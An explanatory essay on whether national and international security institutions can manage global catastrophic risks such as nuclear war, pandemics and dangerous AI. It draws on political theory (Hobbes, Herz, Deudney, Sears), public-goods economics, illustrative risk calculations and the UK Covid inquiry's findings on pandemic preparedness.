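# Can state security institutions manage global catastrophic risks?

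## What are state security institutions, and how would we tell whether they are adequate?

State security institutions are the organisations that states use to protect their people from grave harm. They include national bodies, such as armed forces, intelligence services and emergency agencies, and intergovernmental ones, such as the United Nations Security Council, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization (WHO) in its emergency role.

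States built most of their national institutions to guard against invaders and internal enemies. Recchia and Belfield, two risk researchers at the University of Cambridge, describe defence forces as a response to foreign armies and link the rise of domestic security agencies in the twentieth century to organised crime, terrorism, political extremism and espionage. Institutions designed for these threats are poorly suited to pandemics and dangerous artificial intelligence, either of which could begin by accident in a laboratory or data centre and harm people in countries that had no part in the mistake. They are somewhat better suited to nuclear war, because defence ministries plan for nuclear attacks. But a nuclear war could also start from a false alarm in a command centre, and its smoke and fallout would drift over neutral countries.

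### Catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would seriously damage human well-being across the world. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, define the term this way without setting a precise threshold. They count a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, even if some region escapes unharmed, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake. Anything in between is a matter of judgement. Many past events were large enough to qualify, including the Black Death, the 1918 influenza pandemic, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

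An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of human prospects. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but few global catastrophes would be existential. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, which contains a 2022 act on the subject, defines existential risk more narrowly, as extinction only, so a permanent worldwide tyranny would not count. Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition would include such a tyranny if it drastically and permanently reduced the quality of life. Philosophers have not settled on a definition either, and Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys competing ones, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value.

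The distinction matters for institutions mostly because it affects whether they can learn from a disaster. Governments can hold inquiries and rewrite their plans after a pandemic that kills ten million people, but nobody can do that after an existential catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic therefore argue that protection has to come before the first event.

### Harm that crosses borders

A hazard is transboundary if it arises in one country and can harm people in others, whatever those others do at their own borders. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted a similar concept in its *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001). The articles define transboundary harm as harm in places under another state's jurisdiction or control, whether or not the two states share a border. They cover both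 a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. Global catastrophic risks are usually of the second kind.

The duties are demanding on paper. The state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or minimise the risk. It must require prior authorisation for the activity, assess the danger, notify the states likely to be harmed and wait up to six months for their reply before deciding whether to authorise it. It must also monitor the activity, prepare contingency plans and give immediate warning of an emergency.

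Two provisions weaken the draft articles for security purposes. A state may withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, though it must still cooperate in good faith. And if consultations fail, the state of origin may authorise the activity anyway, as long as it takes the other states' interests into account. The articles also apply only to harm through physical consequences, which clearly covers an escaped virus but less clearly a harmful computer program. States have not turned the draft into a treaty, although customary law also includes a duty to prevent serious cross-border harm.

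### Authority and control

The state of origin keeps the final say because it is legally sovereign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines the core meaning of sovereignty as supreme authority within a territory. It distinguishes authority, a right to command and be obeyed, from the power to make people comply. The UN Charter protects sovereignty by prohibiting attacks on a state's political independence and sharply restricting intervention in its domestic affairs.

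Control is the practical ability to decide what happens in a territory or across its borders, and a state can have the legal right to do this without the ability. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, found that people use "sovereignty" to mean four things: control over movement across borders, effective government at home, freedom from outside authority, and recognition by other states. A state can have some of these without the others. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its borders, yet no outside power governed it. The eastern European states of the Cold War had full recognition while the Soviet Union shaped their governments.

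Public health is one of Krasner's examples of how a government can lose control while keeping its authority. Its right to manage its border is undisputed, but people carry disease across faster than officials can act. The government may trade some authority for control by accepting foreign inspectors on condition that its neighbours do the same. Krasner calls such bargains contracts, and counts them as a use of a state's legal standing as much as a limit on its autonomy. So giving up some autonomy need not make a state less safe, and refusing every outside check does not in itself make it safer. A particular bargain may still not be worth the autonomy lost.

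International relations scholars use "anarchy" to mean the absence of an authority above states, not disorder. States under anarchy trade, form alliances and mostly keep their treaties. *The Assumption of Anarchy in International Relations Theory* argues that the concept draws too sharp a line between domestic and international politics, and that anarchy together with interdependence describes the system better. That seems right for global hazards, because states depend on one another's laboratories and launch procedures but have no common superior who could set rules for them.

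### Who does what

Armed forces repel attacks and, in the nuclear-armed states, practise deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Intelligence services look for warning signs, including foreign weapons programmes. Emergency agencies plan for disasters and organise relief. Outside these institutions, health ministries, science agencies and private firms hold much of the relevant knowledge. The U.S. Code, for example, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic risk with officials from sixteen other groups of offices, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Geological Survey and NASA.

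Alliances pool military strength against an attacker. Members of NATO, the largest alliance, agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. This promise does not obviously apply to a hazard without an attacker.

The UN Security Council has the widest powers of any international security body. The UN Charter gives the Council's fifteen members primary responsibility for international peace, and they can impose sanctions or authorise force in decisions that bind every UN member. A substantive decision needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. These five are also the states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed, and each can block Council action against itself. *A system under stress* (Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape), the conclusion to a 2026 risk report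 from the Global Challenges Foundation, lists the Council among the bodies held back by gridlock, weak enforcement and underfunding.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and applies safeguards, which use inspectors, cameras and records of nuclear material to check whether a state is diverting any to weapons. Safeguards are a form of verification, which means checking commitments through inspection, data or remote sensing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its non-nuclear-armed members to accept safeguards but does not extend them to the arsenals of its five nuclear-armed members. The agency has no force of its own, but if it finds a breach, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

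The WHO's emergency role is based on the International Health Regulations, which require states to notify it within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international health emergency. The WHO can then ask for information, declare an emergency and recommend measures. States are not legally required to follow the recommendations, and WHO investigators need the host government's consent to enter the country.

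The specialised bodies for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) are very young. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and several other governments set up similar offices. These bodies test models for dangerous abilities and advise ministers. The British institute was set up to do research and testing, without a regulator's power to forbid a release.

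### Five tasks

To judge whether security institutions are adequate, we can identify the tasks needed to keep a hazard from becoming a catastrophe, then see who does them. This is more useful than examining mandates, which are weak evidence of whether people are safe. An adequate system must detect the hazard, restrain those who create it, verify that restraint, respond when prevention fails, and recover afterwards.

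| Task | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Spot a secret weapons programme; tell a real launch from a false alarm | Notice an unusual cluster of illness | Find a dangerous ability before release |
| Restrain | Limit arsenals and the ways to launch them | Set and enforce rules for risky laboratory work | Hold back an unsafe model |
| Verify | Inspect fuel plants; count launchers | Check laboratories against the rules | Audit data centres and developers' tests |
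| Respond | Halt escalation after a first use | Isolate cases; make and share vaccines | Shut down or isolate a system already in use |
| Recover | Feed people after harvests fail | Restore hospitals and supply chains | Rebuild damaged networks and services |

The published work most similar to this test is *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg. It separates prevention, response (once a catastrophe has begun but before it reaches global scale) and resilience (humanity's ability to survive a global catastrophe). The five tasks divide prevention more finely because, in a world of sovereign states, different bodies detect, restrain and verify, with very different powers.

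Layers help because a hazard has to get through all of them to cause permanent ruin. Suppose prevention fails one time in ten, response then fails one time in ten, and recovery then does too. Only one hazard in a thousand would end in permanent ruin, and halving the failure rate of any one layer would halve that total. Real systems are less safe than this calculation suggests, because their layers can fail together. A great-power war, for example, would damage inspection, vaccine supply and food aid at the same time.

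The test applies to the system as a whole. The WHO does not have to police laboratories if another body does, and a gap exists only when nobody performs a task. Not every hazard requires all five tasks. People do not create asteroids, so restraint and verification are not needed. This may partly explain why cooperation on asteroids has gone comparatively well. According to Mineur and colleagues, an impact probability above one per cent triggers a coordinated international response, while no comparable arrangement exists for a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation.

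*Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that a focus on discrete hazards, which is where this test starts, is too narrow, because catastrophe may also come from social vulnerabilities and from the interaction of processes that look harmless one at a time. The last two tasks partly answer this objection, since food stocks and working hospitals help whatever the cause. But a slow decline with many small causes has no single moment of detection and no obvious party to restrain.

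Whether an institution is adequate also depends on whose safety counts. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed that security policy should protect humankind, rather than the state, from such threats, and warned that the national-security frame could even make them worse. An arsenal may protect one country's people by deterring a rival, while increasing the risk to everyone else. Defenders of the national frame can reply that governments answer to their own citizens, and that an institution with a duty to all of humanity may in practice answer to nobody. Assessing institutions against the five tasks does not settle this disagreement, but it does require counting the harm abroad.

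### Judging institutions against events that rarely happen

No system performs these tasks perfectly, so adequacy is a matter of degree. It depends on how much an institution lowers the probability of catastrophe or the damage from one, and at what cost. We would normally judge this from past catastrophes, but most of these hazards have caused few or none.

We can learn something from a record with no catastrophes, but less than people tend to think. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, p. The chance of n years in a row without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a p of roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. *Missing data as data* gives the general form, in which the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of an event absent from n observations runs from zero to 3/n. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August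 1945. Those 81 years are compatible with a yearly risk close to zero, but also with one of up to about 3.7 per cent, at which the probability of a nuclear war within the next fifty years would be around 85 per cent. They do count against a very high risk, since at 10 per cent a year the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be about 1 in 5,000.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions also apply to security institutions. Governments keep many nuclear false alarms secret, so outsiders cannot know how often the system came close to disaster. The guidance also reserves the rule of three for samples above thirty, and frontier AI's history of only a few years is too short to provide one.

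Research on large wars has far more data but faces the same difficulty. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails (2020)* puts the average wait between conflicts with at least 10 million casualties at 136 years, with a mean absolute deviation of 267 years. Because these waits are so long and irregular, the seven decades without a world war that the book considers prove little about the chance of a third. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars (2019)* simulates a model in which the underlying risk of war never changes, and finds that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another hundred years before chance became an implausible explanation. *Decline of war or end of positive check (2020)*, however, reports that wars have not become more severe despite strong population growth, and cites other work that does find a downward trend. The peace may well reflect a real fall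 in the risk of war, and institutions may have helped to produce it, but its length alone cannot establish either.

It would also be a mistake to conclude from one catastrophe that a system was worthless. A system that cut a yearly risk from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent would have done enormous good, even though it could still fail the next year.

Adequacy is also hard to judge because the underlying risk changes as arsenals grow and technology spreads. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that for some hazards, such as a serious biological attack within the next decade, no rigorous method can produce a probability. Extinction adds a selection effect, because nobody would be left to record it, so anyone looking back will always see a history without one.

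The five tasks partly solve this problem, because institutions often perform parts of them. Ordinary outbreaks show how quickly health agencies detect and report disease. Inspections test whether agencies can find undeclared material. Exercises, false alarms and small accidents test how institutions respond. This evidence is indirect, since a system that copes with small outbreaks may fail in a large one, but it accumulates over years rather than centuries.

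Finally, judging whether state institutions are adequate requires comparing them with the alternatives. Lopez-Claros and Miller (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argue that these risks exceed what any single state can manage and that institutions are falling further behind them. Both favour revising the UN Charter. Even if they are right about the shortfall, a new body might not do better. An inspectorate with unlimited rights of entry would achieve little if the states that most needed inspection refused to join. A new precaution can also create hazards, such as a powerful agency that someone captures and misuses.

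A fair test compares an existing institution not with an ideal but with having no institution at all, and with an alternative that states could plausibly accept and run, taking into account the drawbacks of switching to it. An institution that passes this test now may fail it later, because what states will accept changes. Before 1957 no international agency inspected nuclear plants, and most governments now treat such inspections as routine.

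## Why might a state be unable to protect its people alone?

Several political theorists argue that a government could stockpile vaccines, train inspectors and rehearse for disasters and still leave its people exposed, because the worst hazards can start in places that no single government controls. Their argument begins with an old account of what states are for.

### Obedience in return for protection

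The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, at the end of the English civil wars. He argued that people without a government live in constant fear because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by surprise or with help from others. Since nobody's own strength can make them safe, people have good reason to accept a common ruler, the sovereign, who keeps the peace among them and defends them against outsiders. In return, they owe the sovereign obedience. "The end of obedience is protection," Hobbes wrote, and he concluded that the duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect.

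Hobbes did not propose a sovereign to rule over states, though he described kings as permanently ready for war, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' lands. He thought their subjects could still work and prosper, so anarchy among states did not cause the misery it caused among individuals.

This reasoning depends on the weapons of the time, since in 1651 a king could not destroy a neighbouring kingdom as quickly as one person can kill another. If that changed, states would be in much the same position as Hobbes's individuals, and his reason for leaving them without a superior would weaken. But the bargain does not require perfect safety. Hobbes frees subjects from their duty when their sovereign's forces have lost for good, not whenever an enemy burns a town. The theorists who followed him therefore had to show more than that states sometimes fail to protect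 their people.

### Herz and the hard shell

John Herz, a German-Jewish legal scholar, left Nazi Germany and became a political scientist in the United States. *John H. Herz* (Stirk, 2005) traces Herz's interest in the fragility of states to the 1930s. In 1939 Herz wrote that anyone watching the society of states collapse could understand why Hobbes had been willing to give a ruler so much power. In the same essay he warned that a world under one dominant state would not be free of domination.

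Herz made his best-known argument in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), which called the nation-state the "basic protective unit" and said that its meaning and function had become doubtful. He held that military technology helps decide which political units can protect people. Gunpowder had ruined the castle and the walled town as refuges. Larger states with defended frontiers replaced them, and people inside were fairly safe as long as the army held the border. Herz called this defended frontier the state's "hard shell".

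Herz found the idea in the philosopher Leibniz, who thought that a sovereign must be able to constrain his subjects while keeping other rulers' garrisons out of his lands. A state needed a minimum size to do this. Herz noted that the League of Nations turned down applicants too small to defend themselves, such as Liechtenstein, while the United Nations hardly considered the question.

According to Stirk, Herz thought that economic blockade, ideological propaganda and air warfare had cracked the state's protective shell, and that nuclear weapons then bypassed it altogether. Suppose a country's air defences shoot down 90 of every 100 attacking bombers. This is an excellent defence against ordinary bombs, because the attacker will run out of aircraft and crews before it can destroy the country. But if each bomber carries a nuclear weapon, the ten that get through can destroy ten cities in one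 night.

Herz quoted Benjamin Franklin, who had imagined something like this long before it was possible. After watching an early balloon ascent in Paris in 1783, Franklin pictured ten thousand soldiers landing from the clouds before any ruler could gather a force to meet them. He hoped that this would convince sovereigns of the folly of war. No such invasion took place, which is a reason for some caution about predicting that a new machine will end the state.

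A nuclear-armed state can still try to protect its people through deterrence, but deterrence depends on influencing an enemy's decision, whereas the hard shell worked whatever the enemy decided. Herz doubted that deterrence was reliable. He argued that each side may want to avoid a suicidal war but has to allow for the chance that the other will act irrationally, then for the other side making the same allowance, and so on without end. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz disagreed, and thought that a world with two superpowers was more predictable.

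### Did the state's survival prove Herz wrong?

Herz withdrew part of his claim eleven years later, in *The Territorial State Revisited* (Herz, 1968). The journal introduced the essay by saying that he "handsomely retracts" some of his earlier ideas. Stirk reports that Herz now considered the 1957 article somewhat rash and saw signs of a "new territoriality". One sign was that a superpower could launch intercontinental missiles from its own soil, which made bases on its allies' territory less important. But Herz thought it was almost too late for the new territoriality to develop, and that the alternative was "genuine, raw chaos" rather than government above the state.

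This was a retreat from the earlier position mainly on whether states would last, and much less on whether they could protect their people. Missiles reduced the need for foreign bases, but they did not keep out the other side's missiles.

The United Nations had 82 members at the end of 1957 and has 193 today, so if Herz was forecasting the disappearance of the state, the forecast failed. But the survival of states is weak evidence that they can stop a missile, because people may have good reasons to support a government that cannot. States also run courts, schools and pensions, and Herz himself later observed that welfare had helped to make Western states legitimate. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also weak evidence, for the statistical reasons already given.

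*The territorial trap* makes a related complaint, that participants in the debate Herz started have mostly asked whether the territorial state still exists rather than how its role changes with historical circumstances. That role has changed before. Holsti (2009) points out in *Territoriality* that surveyed borders go back only to the seventeenth century, and that most earlier kingdoms and empires had no such fixed lines.

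The hard shell also still matters against some dangers, since armies can stop conquest. In 2022 Ukraine's army drove Russian troops back from Kyiv, although Russia had one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Herz's argument is strongest for destruction at a distance, where the attacker does not need to cross or hold ground.

### Deudney: how far violence reaches

Daniel Deudney, an American political theorist, turned this history into a general theory. His main concept is violence interdependence, the degree to which people or groups can do serious violence to one another. Groups can live safely without a common authority where violence interdependence is low because distances are long and weapons weak. Anarchy becomes too dangerous where it is so intense that any group can destroy the others before anyone has time to respond. As weapons improve, the area of intense violence interdependence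 grows, and security requires a larger political unit. A village may once have been large enough. Later, security required a kingdom, and Deudney argues that since 1945 it has required arrangements covering the whole planet.

A state's ability to protect its people depends on geography as well as technology. Deudney's *Geopolitics as theory* describes the "forces of destruction" as a product of the two, and claims that they determine which "modes of protection" work. The English Channel, for example, was a serious obstacle to an army in 1800 but a minor one to a bomber in 1940. Deudney calls one mode of protection the "real-state", after the state as it is usually described by realists, who explain world politics mainly through power and security. It has a single central authority that controls violence at home and relies on its own military strength against other states. *Nuclear Weapons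 and the Waning of the Real-State* (Deudney, 1995) argues that this mode of protection has declined in the nuclear age.

Deudney's chapter *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* gives the most detailed recent account of why a state might be unable to protect its people alone. It summarises a school of thought rather than trying to prove it right. It describes increases in the amount, speed and reach of destruction. A ballistic missile can travel between almost any two places on Earth in under an hour, which leaves a government little time to mobilise or even to think. Deudney says that transport speeds rose by some four orders of magnitude between the railway and the missile. This looks too high, since going from a train at 100 kilometres an hour to a missile at about 25,000 is a 250-fold increase, or between two and three orders of magnitude, but the smaller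 increase still supports his point.

Climate research strengthened the argument in the 1980s. Scientists calculated that soot from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and cool the interiors of continents for several years, ruining harvests. Deudney calls the result "self-assured destruction", because a large attack could devastate the attacker's own country even if nobody fired back. Good diplomacy and border defences would not protect neutral states from these effects.

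He adds that citizens now give up more in return for the state's protection, which has become less certain. He argues that building and maintaining nuclear arsenals has made states more secretive and less accountable to voters, and that guarding against nuclear terrorism erodes individual rights.

Deudney contrasts this school with two others. One expects states to deal with nuclear weapons as they dealt with earlier weapons, through better strategy and forces. The other would keep the system of states and rely on deterrence, supported by diplomacy and arms control. Its members can accept nearly every fact above and still reject the conclusion that intense violence interdependence makes anarchy intolerable, because they think fear of retaliation makes it manageable. Deudney favours a system of mutual restraints over a single world state.

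### Sears: protecting humankind

*International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021), by the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears, extends the theory from nuclear weapons to a growing range of human-made dangers to civilisation and human survival. Sears argues that national protection is no longer adequate against the forces of destruction at three levels: practice (war, military force and the balance of power), political structure (separate nation-states under anarchy) and ideology (including the belief that each state should put its own security first and rely on itself).

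If a disaster would end civilisation everywhere, no nation can survive it by being stronger than the others. Sears calls this "survival interdependence". It means that a policy aimed only at national survival has the wrong target. Sears used this reasoning when he proposed the concept of existential security in 2020. He criticised the national-security frame and also saw serious limitations in human security, a framework for protecting individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence.

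The theory explains what kind of protection would work, but it does not show that states will build it. Sears's doctoral dissertation attributes this gap mainly to rivalry between great powers. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post that collects the abstracts of his work, also includes the abstract of a much more speculative paper, suggesting that intelligent species may generally learn to destroy themselves before they learn to govern themselves. That would explain why we have found no sign of any others, but we have no other civilisations to check it against, so it adds little to the case.

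Sears compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence, and found that only China, Russia and the United States have the means to threaten humanity. Survival interdependence is therefore very uneven, because almost every country is exposed to the danger while a few have most of the power to create or reduce it.

### Three kinds of shared good

Herz, Deudney and Sears explain why a state may be unable to keep harm out, while economists have studied why a state may fail to help provide protection even when it could. Safety from a global hazard is a public good, since people in one country enjoy it without leaving less for anyone else, and nobody can easily exclude those who did not contribute.

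In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that the incentives to contribute to a public good depend on how individual contributions combine. The level of the good may equal the sum of states' contributions, the largest contribution or the smallest.

| Type of good | Its level equals | Hazard | What one state can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | The total of all contributions | Climate change | Reduce the harm in proportion to its own share |
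| Best-shot | The largest single contribution | An asteroid on course for Earth | Protect everyone, if it has the technology |
| Weakest-link | The smallest contribution | An outbreak that could spread worldwide | Very little, if another state fails to contain it |

Climate change is a case of summation because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. The soot from a nuclear war would add up in a similar way. Each state is tempted to leave the work to others because it bears the full burden of its own effort but receives only part of the benefit.

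Asteroid deflection is a best-shot good, because once one country deflects a dangerous asteroid, a second successful mission adds almost nothing. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and measurably changed its orbit. A rich state may well pay for a deflection by itself, because an impact would kill some of its own people. At least the few states with a space programme of that quality can therefore protect their people from such hazards alone.

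Hirshleifer illustrated the weakest-link case with a flat, circular island on which each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall at its edge. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, and making the others higher does not help. Smallpox posed the same problem. Most of the world was free of the disease years before the last natural case, in Somalia in 1977. Some countries had already stopped routine vaccination, but they still had to watch for imported cases and vaccinate travellers and others at risk until the virus was eliminated there too. Rich states therefore have a selfish reason to pay for a poor neighbour's defences, though money helps less when the neighbour has the means to contain the danger and chooses not to.

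Real hazards rarely fit only one type. Containing an outbreak is close to a weakest-link good, though a country can still reduce its own losses with good hospitals, and an island can close its borders. Inventing a vaccine is a best-shot good, since others can copy or buy what one laboratory discovers. Advanced AI is also mixed. One developer could find a method for making models safe, and the rest could adopt it. But if one developer publishes a dangerous model that anyone can download and copy, that can undo the restraint of all the others.

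### Two illustrative calculations

The numbers in these examples are invented. They show how the reasoning works and are not estimates of any actual risk.

Suppose that ten actors, which could be states, laboratories or companies, each have a 0.1 per cent chance every year of causing a global catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. Each actor gets through a given year safely with probability 0.999. Ten actors over 50 years make 500 such trials, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

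1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

If one government halves the risk from its own actor, the total falls only to about 38 per cent. Removing that risk completely would lower the total to about 36 per cent, while halving the risk from all ten actors would lower it to about 22 per cent. The government in this example may be very competent at home, but nearly all the danger to its people comes from the other nine actors.

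The independence assumption is questionable because actors often share causes of failure, such as the same faulty software or the same international crisis. If in any year either all ten failed or none did, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years would be only about 5 per cent, even though each actor would be as dangerous as before. The 39 per cent figure is close to the highest possible for these individual risks, because the yearly chance of a catastrophe cannot exceed the sum of the ten, which is 1 per cent.

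Assuming independence can also mislead in the other direction, because each actor's risk may depend on what the others do. Nuclear war usually requires at least two parties. When one state builds weapons for its own defence, its rival may feel less safe and put its forces on higher alert, which raises the danger for both. Herz named this the security dilemma. Restraint can also spread. A government that persuades the other nine to copy its precautions achieves a much larger reduction in risk than the fall from 39 to 38 per cent.

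Assuming equal risks is even less realistic. Suppose one actor has a yearly risk of 0.91 per cent and each of the other nine has 0.01 per cent. The total risk over 50 years is still about 39 per cent, but if the most dangerous actor halves its risk, the total drops to about 24 per cent. A state responsible for most of a hazard can do a great deal alone to reduce it, and Sears's finding about three great powers suggests that such concentration may be common. When risk is concentrated this way, people in the other states depend more on decisions made elsewhere.

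A state may also be unwilling to pay for a safety measure that mostly benefits other countries. Suppose a state has 4 per cent of the world's population, and a measure would cost it 10 billion dollars and bring the world 100 billion dollars of benefit, spread evenly among people. The state's own people would receive 4 billion dollars of this. If the state counts only that benefit, it will decline the measure, and the world will lose a net gain of 90 billion dollars. The decision is rational on those terms, and the officials may have served their voters as they promised to.

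This result depends on the state's size. With these figures, any state that receives more than a tenth of the benefit should pay for the measure alone. India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people, so each would gain over 16 billion dollars. The United States has only about 4 per cent of the population but roughly a quarter of the world's economic output. If the benefit were avoided economic losses, in proportion to output, it would gain about 25 billion dollars and should also pay. The economist Mancur Olson made the general point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group may get its shared good if one member gains enough to provide it alone.

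Small groups can sometimes do the same. Three states with 4 per cent of the population each would together receive 12 billion dollars. If they split the cost equally, each would pay about 3.3 billion dollars and receive 4 billion. They would still have to agree on the shares, and each would prefer the other two to find a different partner, because it would then benefit without paying. But this is much easier than getting nearly two hundred governments to sign and obey a treaty.

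### Whose security is existential security?

In *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit Sears with bringing a real theory of security to the subject. But they object that even if his theory is right about the danger, it could justify giving a few governments too much power.

Hobson and Corry are concerned partly about the word "humanity". Empires have used it, along with "civilisation", while excluding people they regarded as savages. Treating everyone as one endangered population can also hide how some countries create far more of the risk and others suffer far more of the harm. Someone has to decide what humanity needs, and they see a danger that a global security elite would do it within the existing international hierarchy, though they leave the outcome open.

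Hobson and Corry also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and close, like an army at the border, while a risk may be distant and uncertain, and almost anything could contribute to one. Securitisation means persuading an audience that something threatens survival and so justifies exceptional measures. If a risk is enough to justify them, Hobson and Corry see no obvious limit to those measures. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to worldwide surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

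Finally, they doubt that the idea of security can be extended from the nation to the planet unchanged. Its modern form developed from about 1940 around national security institutions, which practise secrecy and divide the world into friends and enemies. Existential security might keep these habits.

A later work in Sears's tradition shows that the first concern is plausible. In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) applies the framework to nuclear weapons and says that it "dismisses the value of human futures" in which advanced civilisation has collapsed. Survivors of such a collapse, or people who live outside advanced civilisation now, might reasonably ask who made that judgement.

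The objection is much weaker against the claim that a state may be unable to protect its people alone. Soot from a nuclear war would cool the fields of neutral countries however "humanity" is defined, and a weak state has at least as much reason as a strong one to want to prevent that. National security has also served the powerful, and keeping it as the only framework leaves the great powers free to impose risks on everyone else. *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age* (Considine, 2025) questions whether survival is the self-evident goal of nuclear politics, since governments now pursue it by threatening total annihilation. Hobson and Corry do establish that a shared danger does not by itself give anyone the right to act for all those in danger.

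Herz tried to avoid this difficulty by appealing to interests. Stirk quotes him as saying that his universalism rested on shared interests in survival, "not on unselfish moral principle", and adds that Herz saw no route to safety except through nation-states. Lewis-Jones similarly concludes that existential security will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security. This would require less of governments than a new loyalty to humankind. But the state with 4 per cent of the world's people was already following its national interest when it declined to pay, so it would also need partners willing to share the cost.

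## How well do national governments prepare for global catastrophes?

A government without willing partners can still detect a hazard on its own territory, respond to it and help its people recover. The COVID-19 pandemic, which killed an estimated 22 million people, tested how well governments do this. It provides much less evidence about restraint and verification, because most governments had no influence over how the outbreak began.

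Britain offers the most detailed evidence. In 2021 its government announced a public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, with legal power to demand documents and sworn testimony. The chair was Heather Hallett, a former Court of Appeal judge. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, concluded that Britain had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone the pandemic, though many people in 2019 had thought it one of the best-prepared countries in the world.

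### Planning for the wrong pandemic

British officials planned around "reasonable worst-case scenarios", each representing a group of similar risks. The 2019 risk assessment had one scenario for pandemic influenza, with 820,000 deaths, and another for all other new infectious diseases, with 200 deaths. By June 2023, COVID-19 had killed over 225,000 people in the UK. The health department had based the 200-death scenario solely on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Its expert advisers had called an outbreak of that kind likely, but warned that they could not estimate anything beyond it.

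As a result, preparations for small and large outbreaks had little in common. For a small outbreak of a dangerous airborne disease, England had contact tracers and four specialist centres with eight beds between them. For a pandemic, it had a flu strategy from 2011, which assumed nobody could stop the virus and aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in fifteen weeks. Nobody had built a system that could extend testing, tracing and isolation to many thousands of cases. The risk assessments repeatedly mentioned a national plan for SARS, but the government could not produce it for Hallett, who doubted it had ever existed.

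Officials had good reasons for putting flu first. It had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century, experts across the West ranked it highest, and Hallett agrees that it remains the greatest risk. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, said her staff lacked the capacity to plan for many different pandemics. Hallett also accepts that no one could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. But SARS and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus first identified in 2012, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and one expert witness called it a "reasonable bet". The 2011 strategy would also have worked badly in a severe flu pandemic, since it included little on how to prevent the predicted deaths.

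### Exercises that found the gaps

In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated a MERS outbreak in England that grew to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. The participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during a real MERS outbreak the year before. They asked for a briefing on the Korean experience, a plan to expand testing, and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary self-isolation. The health department never assigned these actions to anyone, and nobody wrote the briefing. In September 2020, the department acknowledged that a better understanding of Asian countries' responses might have helped it build testing systems earlier.

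In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of a flu pandemic. Its report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. A ministerial committee discussed the exercise in February 2017, ordered further work and never met again. The board it set up to do this work did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when much of the government's planning staff was preparing for a possible no-deal Brexit. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete.

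Two former ministers told the inquiry that the no-deal preparations had helped too, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about its supply chains. Hallett accepts that there were benefits, but she concludes that a system that has to stop preparing for one emergency to prepare for another is under constant strain.

### The lost month

The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, covers ministers' decisions after the virus appeared. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, the Cabinet did not meet during that month's school holiday, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no meetings of the government's emergency committee.

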